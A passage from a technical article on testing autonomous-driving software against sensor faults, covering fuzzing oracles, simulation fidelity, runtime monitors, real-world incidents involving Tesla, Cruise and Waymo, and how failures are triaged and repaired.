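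The search itself also seems to help. Replacing it with random parameters, while keeping the same scenarios and number of variants, revealed fewer violations for every fault. Many fuzzing studies lack this kind of equal comparison.

The counts are less reliable, because they depend on how severe each fault can become. Contaminating the LiDAR alone caused 85.8 violations, but rain on both the camera and LiDAR caused only 38.7. Rain on both sensors is unlikely to be safer than rain on one, so the LiDAR test probably included much heavier contamination, such as snow or mud.

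Tian and colleagues also ran corruptions from an older benchmark through the same search and scenarios. The benchmark's misalignment caused 52.5 violations, while FADE's, which combines a turn and a shift, caused 95.9. They conclude that FADE is more effective, but since only the fault models differed, FADE's misalignment may have been more severe. A table listing the smallest angle at which Apollo fails would be more useful than either count.

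### When a safe stop counts as a violation

FADE's oracle reports a violation if the reference run was clean and, in the run with the fault, the car does any of the following:

- it collides with something;
- it blocks or interrupts another road user;
- it speeds or runs a red light;
- it fails to reach the destination that it reached in the reference run.

The last item can make the oracle report a violation when the car has responded safely to a fault. Suppose the lane beside the truck is free, and in the reference run the car changes lanes, passes the truck and reaches its destination. In the run with the fault, the LiDAR has turned by 3°, and the software detects that it no longer matches the camera, slows the car down and stops at the side of the road. A cautious engineer would want this, but because the car has not reached its destination, the oracle reports a violation, just as it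 would if the car had hit the truck at full speed.

The "blocking" rule has the same weakness, since almost any stop in traffic delays someone. Stopping needlessly is a failure, as the PlanFuzz attacks showed, but stopping is reasonable when a car's main sensor is no longer reliable.

FADE's total of 9.4 includes different kinds of events caused by the white balance fault. A reddish tint in the image made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red, so it stopped and held up traffic. A yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through.

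Path deviation may also bias the search towards variants that make the car stop. Suppose the simulator records ten positions a second, and the reference car drives on at 15 m/s while the car with the fault stands still. After 20 s, the path deviation is about 30,000 m. Stopping 9 m too close to the truck adds only 1,800 m in the same time. The search still keeps variants that bring the car close to a collision because of their risk score, but it can also keep a variant that only makes the car stop early, based on path deviation alone.

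The oracle can also miss unsafe driving. It doesn't require a minimum distance, so it reports no failure when a car passes 10 cm from a pedestrian without breaking a traffic rule or delaying anyone.

Tian and colleagues don't break the totals down by type of violation, and they leave severity to future work. The 95 violations from a turned LiDAR could therefore be mostly collisions or mostly stops, and Apollo may tolerate LiDAR faults better than one would conclude from the totals.

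This would be fairly easy to fix, because FADE already records every vehicle's position, speed and direction throughout each run. A tester could use those logs to separately list collisions (with impact speeds), traffic offences, blocked vehicles and unfinished trips, without running new simulations. For unfinished trips, the log should also include where the car stopped and whether the software had reported a sensor problem.

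### The same faults on a real vehicle

Tian and colleagues also reproduced some of the failures with a real vehicle running Apollo. They chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation and that they could imitate without damaging the sensors. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the LiDAR by hand, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes took the place of other road users.

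For each fault, they picked ten simulated failures, and they repeated this selection five times:

| Fault | Average share of failures that recurred | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% | 50–70% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| LiDAR shifted | 80% | 70–90% |
| LiDAR turned | 82% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% | 80–100% |

Few studies of this kind include a real vehicle. These results are good evidence that the simulated failures were not just products of the simulator. They also suggest that simulation was less accurate for the camera than for the LiDAR, since about 40% of the camera failures did not recur.

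The experiment has two gaps, however. Tian and colleagues retested only failures, so they didn't check whether faults that seemed harmless in simulation, such as mist, were also harmless on the road, which matters more for safety. They also don't describe any real drives without the fault, so if the vehicle had trouble with a particular arrangement of boxes anyway, that case would still count as a recurrence.

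Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the images. Rendered images may differ from the photographs a detector was trained on, so its confidence in the truck could be 0.7 in the simulator and 0.93 on a real road. A mild blur might then push it below the 0.5 threshold only in the simulator. Blur can also cause a miss only on the real road if the simulated scene is too clean, with no reflections, dirt or clutter behind the truck.

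A tester can check for this with little effort by applying the same blur to real and simulated images of similar scenes and comparing how much the detector's confidence score drops. If the drops differ greatly, failures that depend on that blur need to be tested on a real vehicle before anyone relies on them.

### When the same test gives different results

Comparing two runs assumes that they differ only in the fault, which simulators don't guarantee. One of the three CARLA bugs that Kim and colleagues found occasionally made the simulator give inconsistent results. Another made it apply the driving system's commands incorrectly, so a car that was meant to turn left crashed into a building.

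Timing is a common cause of such differences. If the computer falls behind, the driving system may miss frames it would have received on another run. Kim and colleagues therefore made the driving system follow the simulator's clock, so it waits when the simulation is slow.

Measuring the system can also disturb its timing. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) used neuron coverage of Apollo's detectors as one form of feedback for altering scenes. Computing the coverage took so long that Apollo would have dropped frames, so the researchers slowed the simulator to one-fifth of real-time speed.

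Even a little randomness can cause false alarms in a search, because the fuzzer runs many tests. Suppose the car passed the reference run of a difficult scenario but has a 10% chance of failing on any run, with or without a sensor fault. If the fuzzer then tries 40 variants of a harmless fault, the chance that at least one run fails is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. FADE's rule that more than five variants must fail lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 21%. If the car fails only 2% of the time by chance, the rule lowers it from 55% to almost zero.

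Tian and colleagues got similar totals in all ten repetitions and concluded that sensor faults have predictable effects. Because they changed scenario details between repetitions, their result shows that the totals are stable, but not that a particular scenario gives the same result every time.

The best protection is to repeat both runs of any pair that seems to show a failure. If the car hits the truck in 9 of 10 runs with the fault and in none of 10 without it, the fault is almost certainly responsible. If it hits the truck in 2 of 10 runs with the fault and 1 of 10 without it, the tester has learned very little. Repeating only the pairs that seem to show a failure limits the extra simulation time.

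### What it costs

A campaign with 24 faults, 100 scenarios per fault and an assumed 40 variants per scenario needs 96,000 runs. At an assumed 60 s per run, that would take 1,600 hours, or 67 days on one computer, and repeating it ten times would take nearly two years. Twenty computers could finish one campaign in a little over three days. DriveFuzz averaged 150 s per run, which would raise the total for one campaign to 4,000 hours.

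In DriveFuzz, simulation took 94% of the campaign's time, so eliminating all the time spent on mutation, checking and scoring would shorten the campaign by only 6%. Shortening it further would require running fewer simulations or faster ones.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used two simulators for each driving system. The detailed one models the car's physics in full, and the simple one approximates its movement and runs about two to four times as fast. The study first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. Their verdicts matched in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

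That sounds better than it is, because nearly all the agreement was on safe drives. The simple simulators detected only 11% of the detailed simulators' failures for one system and 25% for the other. More than 90% of the failures that they did report did not occur in the detailed version. (Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common than false ones, but their own percentages imply the opposite.)

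They then trained a small classifier to predict from a scenario's settings, such as the speed of a pedestrian, whether the two simulators would agree. SimFusion runs a test in the simple simulator if the classifier is confident that the two will agree, and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same search time, it found 156 failures on average, compared with 74 for the detailed simulator alone, and it used 31% fewer detailed runs. Its failures were also more varied, covering on average 94% of the groups into which Sorokin and colleagues sorted all the failures, compared with 73% for the detailed simulator.

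Testing in a simple simulator misses some dangerous scenarios. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator in a detailed one, 20% failed in one case study and 16% in another. This may be acceptable when the aim is to find as many failures as possible, but a pass in the simple simulator shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

Sensor fuzzing can't use this shortcut directly. The simple simulators save time partly by giving the driving system the true positions of objects, so there is no image or scan to corrupt.

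A tester could work around this in two stages. The tester runs the detector alone on thousands of corrupted frames and notes its typical errors, such as losing the truck for eight frames or placing it 2 m too far to the left. The injector then puts those errors into the object list in the simple simulator. This would quickly show which errors the planner can tolerate, and the tester would run the sensor faults behind the dangerous ones in the detailed simulator. This method would miss errors that develop only as the car reacts, so the tester should also run some randomly chosen faults directly in the detailed simulator.

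### What one carmaker's engineers asked for

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker to learn what people who work on driving systems needed from research. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated each question from 1 to 5.

The question of how to validate a simulation and manage its gap to the real world scored 4.20. Only two questions scored higher, both at 4.40, and both concerned end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate modules for perception and planning. One was how testing has to change for such systems, and the other was how to argue that their testing is complete. With only five raters, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.20, so the order of these three questions means little,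 but all of them clearly matter to this company.

Song and colleagues then searched for research on the two top questions. They judged 17 of 1,389 papers relevant. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate difficult driving scenarios, and only one addresses whether testing is complete. Engineers at this company therefore have many methods for finding more failures but little help in deciding when they have tested enough.

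End-to-end systems also make failures harder to explain. To find the cause of a crash, Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded messages and checked in turn whether the sensors, perception software, planner and controls had worked correctly. An end-to-end network may not produce separate outputs for each of these stages. Comparing runs with and without a fault still works, because it requires only the car's movements. This can show, for example, that a cracked lens causes a collision, but not where in the network the error began.

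One method runs two versions of a driving system through related scenarios and looks for cases in which the newer version behaves worse. The practitioners thought it could support their regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken anything. The method would suit sensor faults well. A team could save the 200 most serious faults from a long campaign, each with its scenario, and run every new version through each scenario with and without the fault. At 60 s per run, the 400 runs would take under seven hours on one computer.

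## Testing whether the system fails gracefully

A driving system fails gracefully if it detects that an input cannot be trusted and switches to a safer, reduced mode of operation in time. FADE's oracle can't measure this, because it can count a safe stop as a violation. A test of graceful failure has to record what the system did between the first bad frame and the end of the run.

### Five steps from a bad frame to a safe stop

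The response has five steps, and any of them can fail. The table shows each step for the example car, assuming its camera lens cracks on the way to the stopped truck.

| Step | What to measure | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the bad input | Time from the first bad frame to the alarm | No alarm, because every image has the right format |
| Contain it | Whether later components still use the bad data | The tracker keeps a wrong speed for the truck after the alarm |
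| Switch mode | Time from the alarm to braking or a lower speed | The alarm reaches a log file but not the planner |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | Where the car stops, how hard it brakes and what it hits on the way | The car stops on a railway crossing |
| Recover | How many good frames the car needs before it drives normally again | The car brakes and accelerates in turn as the fault comes and goes |

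In safety standards, a minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip safely, and a minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there.

If each of the five steps works in 95% of cases and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works in only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of cases. A safe stop doesn't prove that every step worked. The car with the cracked lens may raise no alarm and still stop behind the truck because its LiDAR detected it. The same crack could cause a collision when fog weakens the LiDAR, so the tester should log every step separately.

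The later steps also need tests that don't depend on the first. A tester can trigger the alarm directly and see where the car goes. Triggering it every 1.5 m along a 1 km route takes 667 runs, which at 30 s each is less than six hours of simulation. This would reveal a car that stops on railway crossings, even if its monitors rarely raise an alarm there.

When the car can resume normal driving depends on the kind of fault. Tian and colleagues call damage to a sensor an active fault and interference from the surroundings a passive fault. Raindrops on a lens may clear within seconds, but a crack will remain, so the car shouldn't resume normal driving just because the crack currently covers only empty sky.

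If the software requires 20 good frames in a row before it resumes normal operation, a loose cable that spoils every 20th frame would keep the car in its reduced mode permanently, and one that spoils every 30th would make it switch back and forth every few seconds. A fuzzer can search for these patterns by mixing good and bad frames. A similar mix of good and bad files made Cloudflare's network repeatedly recover and fail.

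### The monitors

A runtime monitor checks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. The simplest monitors enforce the input contract, including its limits on format and freshness. They rarely raise false alarms if the limits are right, but they accept any well-formed image. A freshness check has to run outside the component it monitors, because a LiDAR driver that has crashed can't report that its frames have stopped.

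Other monitors check whether the sensors agree. One simple score divides the difference between two measurements by their normal difference. Suppose the camera and LiDAR normally differ by about 0.3 m on a vehicle's sideways position (one standard deviation), and the alarm limit is four standard deviations. A LiDAR turned by 3° shifts the truck's measured position by 2.1 m at 40 m. That is seven standard deviations, so one frame is enough to raise the alarm. A turn of 1° shifts it by 0.7 m, or 2.3 standard deviations, and raises no alarm. Averaging ten frames would reduce the random part of the difference to about 0.1 m and expose the 1° turn, but collecting them takes a second.

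Two sensors can agree and both be wrong if the same condition impairs them. In thick fog, for example, the camera and the LiDAR may both miss a truck.

Unfamiliar-input detectors measure how much a frame differs from the training data, for example by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. Developers set the threshold using data from ordinary drives, perhaps at a level that 1% of normal frames exceed. Like the automatic image validators, these detectors can accept an image that people can't recognise. They can also flag harmless differences, such as a strange advertisement on the back of the truck, even when the vehicle detector finds the truck with a confidence of 0.93.

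Model uncertainty is the remaining signal. A common way to estimate it is to train several models separately and compare their answers. If five models give the truck confidences of 0.93, 0.91, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.01. If the cracked lens changes these to 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, the standard deviation rises to 0.30. Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one, and models trained on the same data can still all make the same mistake.

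The table shows which faults each monitor would probably catch:

| Fault | Format and freshness | Sensor agreement | Unfamiliar input | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated LiDAR packet | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Frozen camera, new timestamps | Only by comparing contents | Yes, as the truck gets closer | No | No |
| Cracked lens | No | Often | Often | Often |
| LiDAR turned by 3° | No | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
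| Thick fog | No | Not if both sensors miss the truck | Yes | Perhaps |
| Overturned truck | No | If only one sensor detects it | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared several of these monitors in a 2024 paper, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They drove a car in the Udacity simulator under unfamiliar conditions and with deliberately damaged driving models, and checked whether each monitor gave a warning before the car left the road. The monitor that compared several separately trained models detected most failures, often seconds ahead, with no false alarms, and did better than monitors based on autoencoders or on maps of the model's attention.

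The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the measured figure of zero. If a monitor raises no false alarms in H hours of driving, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/H per hour, at 95% confidence. Ten hours without a false alarm would therefore be compatible with a rate of one every three or four hours. A simple simulated track also has far fewer harmless oddities that could trigger a false alarm than a city does.

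### How much delay the car can afford

Suppose it takes 0.3 s from the start of a fault until the car begins to brake, and the fallback brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². The car is driving at 15 m/s, so it needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 m

To trigger this stop, the monitor only has to establish that the data are bad, so the fallback works even if the fault hides the truck completely. If the fault starts when the truck is 60 m away, the car stops 18 m short of it.

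The table shows what happens if the fault starts at 45 m instead:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered in that time | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.5 m | Stops 3 m short | Stops 22 m short |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | Stops just as it reaches the truck | Stops 19 m short |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | Hits the truck at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) | Stops 11 m short |
| 2.0 s | 30 m | Hits the truck at 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) | Hits the truck at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |

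A monitor that averages ten frames to detect a 1° turn would be too slow for gentle braking here. Firm braking makes up for a slow monitor only if the delay is less than 1.75 s.

If the fault starts when the truck is less than 37.5 m away, gentle braking won't be enough even if the alarm is instant. The fallback should therefore use the last object list from before the fault to decide how hard to brake. That list includes the truck, and it would be lost if the software contained the fault by erasing all its stored data.

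The most dangerous fault may be a moderate one. A black image triggers an alarm at once, and a faint blur leaves the truck visible. A blur in between may be strong enough to hide the truck but mild enough to delay the alarm by two seconds. A fuzzer can search for such a blur by varying the fault's strength and starting point and keeping the tests in which the car comes closest to the truck.

### The cost of false alarms

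A false-alarm rate can look low per frame and still make a car unusable. At 10 frames a second, a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. If the software waits for three bad frames in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to one false alarm about every 28 hours. The real rate will probably be higher, because whatever caused the error in one frame is likely to be in the next one too. Waiting for the third frame also delays the reaction by 0.2 s, in which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

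Even at a rate of one every 28 hours, false alarms would greatly outnumber real ones if dangerous faults are rare. If such a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, there are about 36 false alarms for each real one. A fleet of 1,000 cars would make about 36 needless stops per hour of driving.

The danger of each stop depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a following driver is also travelling at 15 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 7 m to avoid hitting it. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the driver needs 22.5 m. A slow monitor therefore makes false alarms more dangerous too, because it forces the fallback to brake harder.

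Needless braking isn't always very harmful in practice. On 2 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its 2022 investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But those cars had a driver who could press the accelerator, whereas a robotaxi that stops by mistake may stay where it is until somebody helps.

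A test report should give the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, along with the share of each type of fault detected and the detection delay. A tester can easily raise the detection rate by lowering the alarm threshold, so that rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Answers without a usable image

Some newer driving research uses vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models could in principle report that the road isn't visible. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presented DriveBench, which tests whether such models base their answers on the images. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, covering perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Its 17 settings include clean images, corrupted images and text with no image.

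The models often gave plausible answers without basing them on the image, according to the summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). The questions are part of the reason. In one set of multiple-choice questions about a vehicle's behaviour, the correct answer was "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a model could get that score without any camera images by always choosing that answer.

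Such a test can hide a total loss of vision. Suppose a model correctly identifies every vehicle that is going straight and half of the others. It scores about 89% (78.6% + 10.7%). If the images turn black and it outputs "Going Straight" every time, it still scores 78.6%, only 11 points lower, although it can no longer recognise any turns. The loss would be clearer in the average of the two groups' scores, which would fall from 75% to 50%.

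Grading open answers has a similar problem. The 2025 paper notes that a GPT model's scores can be distorted when it lacks clear context or marking rules. A fluent description of a road may get a good mark even if the tester removed the image. For a black image, the right answer is that the model can't tell, so the marking rules have to give credit for that answer.

Newer work tries to measure the problem more precisely and to reduce it. The 2025 paper describes HallusionBench, which separates errors caused by language habits from errors in interpreting an image. The paper's own approach adds scene metadata to the model's prompt. That could keep answers correct when a camera fails, but only if the metadata comes from a source that still works, because an object list computed from the same cracked camera would contain the same errors.

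A fuzzer can use a reversed metamorphic relation, in which the output has to change, to test whether a model uses the image. The tester asks "Is there a vehicle ahead?" about a clear image of a truck, then repeats the question for the same image with increasingly thick fog, for a black frame, and for a photograph of an empty road. The answer should change from "yes" to "I can't tell" for the fog and the black frame, and to "no" for the empty road. If the model answers "yes" every time, it is not using the image.

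### Tesla in poor visibility

Three failures on public roads show what can go wrong at different steps. None came from a fuzz test, but each suggests a test that a fuzzer could run.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, so it has no other type of sensor to compare them with. Its fallback is the human driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began to assess whether the system could detect and respond to reduced visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper investigation that can lead to a recall.

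The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

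Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It probably wouldn't have changed the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and six more incidents await analysis.

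On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the time between several events: an obstruction such as fog first comes into view, and the system recognises it, decides whether to stay engaged, alerts the driver and disengages. A test of graceful failure should measure these delays.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It requests counts of correct and false detections, and asks whether changes that reduced needless slowdowns caused the system to miss more real problems.

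Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. In October 2026, the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed the case as an engineering analysis that had not led to a recall.

An alert to a driver has to come earlier than an alarm to a computer. If an attentive driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes about 41 m, so the alert has to come at least 2.75 s before the car would reach the truck. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), stopping takes 120 m, and the alert has to come at least 4 s ahead. An inattentive driver will need longer.

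The corresponding fuzz test adds fog, glare or dust to a simulated drive behind another vehicle. It searches for the visibility at which the detector loses the vehicle ahead and the visibility at which the monitor raises an alarm. If the detector fails when visibility drops to 85 m but the alarm comes only at 60 m, the driver gets no warning of the failure between those two points. The fuzzer should look for the conditions that make this gap widest, such as a low sun behind a white truck, and count an alert as a success only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond.

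### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h).

Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still in this situation. A technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track her.

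The car had detected a problem, switched mode and begun a standard minimal risk manoeuvre, so a test that checked only whether it reached the roadside would have passed it. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to keep driving to do it, which requires working perception. The car's information about its surroundings may be at its worst after a collision.

A fuzzer could start from a simulated collision and alter the data the car receives about it. It could change the apparent direction of the impact, delay the crash signal, or remove the pedestrian from the object list for a few frames. The oracle would report a failure if, after hitting a person, the car moved without good evidence that the person was clear of it. For feedback, the fuzzer could measure how close the software came to classifying the impact as a different type, as PlanFuzz measured how close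 a planner was to stopping.

A rule that the car must never move after a crash would be too strict, because a car that stops on a railway crossing after hitting a plastic bin should probably drive off it. The campaign needs such cases too, so that developers can't pass it by disabling the pull-over altogether.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 vehicles there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

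Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. During a power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Axios reports that cellular networks also failed, which Waymo's account doesn't mention.

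Asking for help is a sensible fallback for one car, but it can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. It warned that this could be hard if the operator treats each car as independent.

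A test with a single simulated car would probably miss all of this. The car would stop at the dark signal, receive a reply within seconds and drive on. A useful fuzz test would simulate dozens or hundreds of cars and vary the number of dark signals, the order in which they fail, the delay of each reply and the share of replies that never arrive. It could use the length of the queue as feedback. The oracle could report a failure if any car blocks a lane for more than a minute, or if a simulated fire engine can't get through.

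Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A fuzzer should corrupt this new input too. For example, it could send a car a false report of a power cut when the lights at the next junction are working, and check that the car still stops at red.

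## Sorting failures, repairing them and judging the evidence

A fuzzing campaign can save thousands of failures, most of which may come from the same few software bugs. Someone has to sort these failures before developers can repair anything, and the sorted list is also much better evidence than the raw count.

### Reproducing and reducing a failure

The tester first reproduces each failure. To make this possible, the fuzzer should save the whole scenario, the random seeds, the software versions and the frame at which the fault began. The corrupted frame alone isn't enough, because a crack in the lens that causes a failure at one moment may be harmless if it appears half a second earlier. Simulators don't always repeat a run exactly, so the tester replays the failure several times. A failure that recurs in 3 of 20 replays still belongs on the list, because it may come from two threads that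 occasionally run in the wrong order.

The violation label saved with a failure also needs checking. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) collected 169 failures from 1,000 DriveFuzz runs and reviewed them by hand. The violations they saw differed from those DriveFuzz had recorded in 13 cases, and they marked 19 cases as uncertain.

The next step is to find the smallest change that still causes the failure. Delta debugging does this by removing parts of the input and keeping each removal after which the failure still occurs. If the car hits the stopped truck in a test with a cracked lens, light fog, a LiDAR turned by 3° and two lost frames, delta debugging would remove some of these four changes and check whether the car still hits the truck.

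| Run | Changes left in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | Hits the truck |
| 2 | Crack, fog | Stops |
| 3 | Turned LiDAR, lost frames | Stops |
| 4 | Fog, turned LiDAR, lost frames | Stops |
| 5 | Crack, turned LiDAR, lost frames | Hits the truck |
| 6 | Crack, turned LiDAR | Hits the truck |
| 7 | Crack | Stops |
| 8 | Turned LiDAR | Stops |

The crack and the turned LiDAR are both necessary for the failure, and the fog and lost frames are irrelevant. The tester can then reduce the LiDAR's angle by repeated halving, as with the visibility limit in fog. The same procedure works on a LiDAR packet, with blocks of bytes in place of the four changes.

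If test reduction checks only that the car still crashes, the smaller test may crash for a different reason without anyone noticing, and the developers will then repair the wrong fault. Each accepted step should therefore keep the same kind of failure in the same place, for example a collision that happens after the truck disappears from the object list.

### Grouping failures and finding the faulty part

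Testers usually group crashes by call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program stopped. This grouping is rough because one bad write to memory can later cause crashes in a dozen unrelated functions, unless AddressSanitizer stops the program first.

A collision has no call stack. The tester can find the faulty part by replacing the output of one component at a time with a correct version, working backwards from the brakes:

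| Replacement | If the car still hits the truck | If it now stops |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fault entirely | An existing bug or the simulator is responsible | The fault matters, so continue |
| Keep the fault, but give the planner the true object list | Planner or control | Look further back |
| Give fusion the correct boxes for each sensor | Fusion | Look further back |
| Give the model a correctly decoded copy of the corrupted frame | Model | Parser or preprocessing |

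In the reduced example above, the car stops if the tester corrects either the camera's boxes or the LiDAR's. The camera's detector missed the truck behind the crack, and the rotated LiDAR placed it in the next lane. The more useful finding is that fusion raised no alarm when the two results conflicted, which would be missed if the crash were blamed on only one of them.

Testers then group failures that have the same reduced fault, faulty component and kind of wrong output. The grouping remains a guess until they try a fix. If one fix removes 40 of the 50 failures in a group, the other 10 have another cause.

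### Making variants that keep the cause

A saved failure is a weak test of a repair, because developers can make that exact drive succeed without curing the fault. It would be better to have a family of drives that fail for the same reason. Cao and colleagues built their tool to make such families from the failures that DriveFuzz finds in Autoware:

1. It collects the scenario, the type of violation and the car's behaviour just before it.
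2. A language model proposes a cause, which lists the objects involved, how they interacted, and which conditions must stay the same.
3. The language model suggests changes to the traffic, route or weather that should preserve those conditions.
4. Ordinary code turns each suggestion into coordinates and rejects impossible ones, such as a vehicle placed off the road.
5. The simulator runs the new scenario, and people compare the video and logs with the original failure.

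In one example, the car in the original drive hit a vehicle blocking its route. A language model given only the scenario and the label "collision" produced a drive in which the car ran a red light instead. When given the proposed cause, the model produced another collision of the original type.

For the main comparison, they used 30 failures and six language models. Each model made one variant per failure with the cause and one without it, for a total of 180 on each side:

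| Result | With the cause | With the label only |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 94 | 87 |
| Cause clearly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Cause clearly or partly preserved | 99 | 80 |

The difference in clear cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). The broader difference is more convincing (p = 0.011). But both calculations treat the 180 pairs as independent when they come from only 30 failures, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. For failures that included a collision, the method did slightly worse than the simple prompt, with 8 clear successes out of 72 compared with the prompt's 11.

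Failures with several types of violation were much harder to preserve. The success rate was 62.5% when the original drive had one type and 5.6% when it had three. Nine failures had no clear success in the first round, so Cao and colleagues fed the results back to one of the models and tried again. This recovered three of the nine within two more rounds, but another 72 variants over the following two rounds recovered none.

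The tool can suggest tests, but people still have to approve them because only about a third of the variants clearly preserve the cause of the failure. A variant is useful for checking a repair only if it failed from that cause before the repair.

### Choosing a repair

**Rejecting the input** suits data that break the contract, such as a truncated packet. It takes little effort and is easy to test, but the car then has to drive without that frame, so a rule that rejects too many inputs shifts the problem to the fallback.

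**Fixing the code** is usually the best repair for a parser, fusion or planner fault. Once a programmer rewrites the braking rule to handle NaN, a test can cover every kind of value the rule might receive.

**Adding a monitor** makes sense when the input is legitimate but doesn't contain enough information. If mud completely hides a truck, no repair to the detector will make it detect the truck. A new monitor can raise false alarms, so it also needs to be tested on hours of ordinary driving.

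**Retraining** is appropriate when the model misses a truck that a person could see, as with the overturned truck. It is a bad response when fog has completely hidden the truck, because training on that image with the label "truck" may teach the model to report trucks in every thick fog.

Retraining also differs from a code fix because it changes the whole model. A fix to the packet decoder shouldn't affect how the camera model detects pedestrians, but retraining on images from cracked lenses might, so engineers can't assume the old test results still apply. The carmaker's engineers who worked with Song and colleagues knew this problem, and rated the question of how to reuse safety evidence across rapid model updates 3.80 out of 5 on average.

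### What retraining has gained

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested retraining on YOLOv3, by then a fairly old detector. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of crowds and reserved 5,000 others for finding failures. An altered picture counted as a failure if the detector's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. They then added the failures to the training set and retrained the detector.

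The table converts their average relative gains, for detectors retrained on ordinary changes such as brightness and sharpness, into approximate scores out of 100:

| Test images | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 54.8 | 26% |
| Corrupted | 25.3 | 34.7 | 37% |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 46.2 | 61% |

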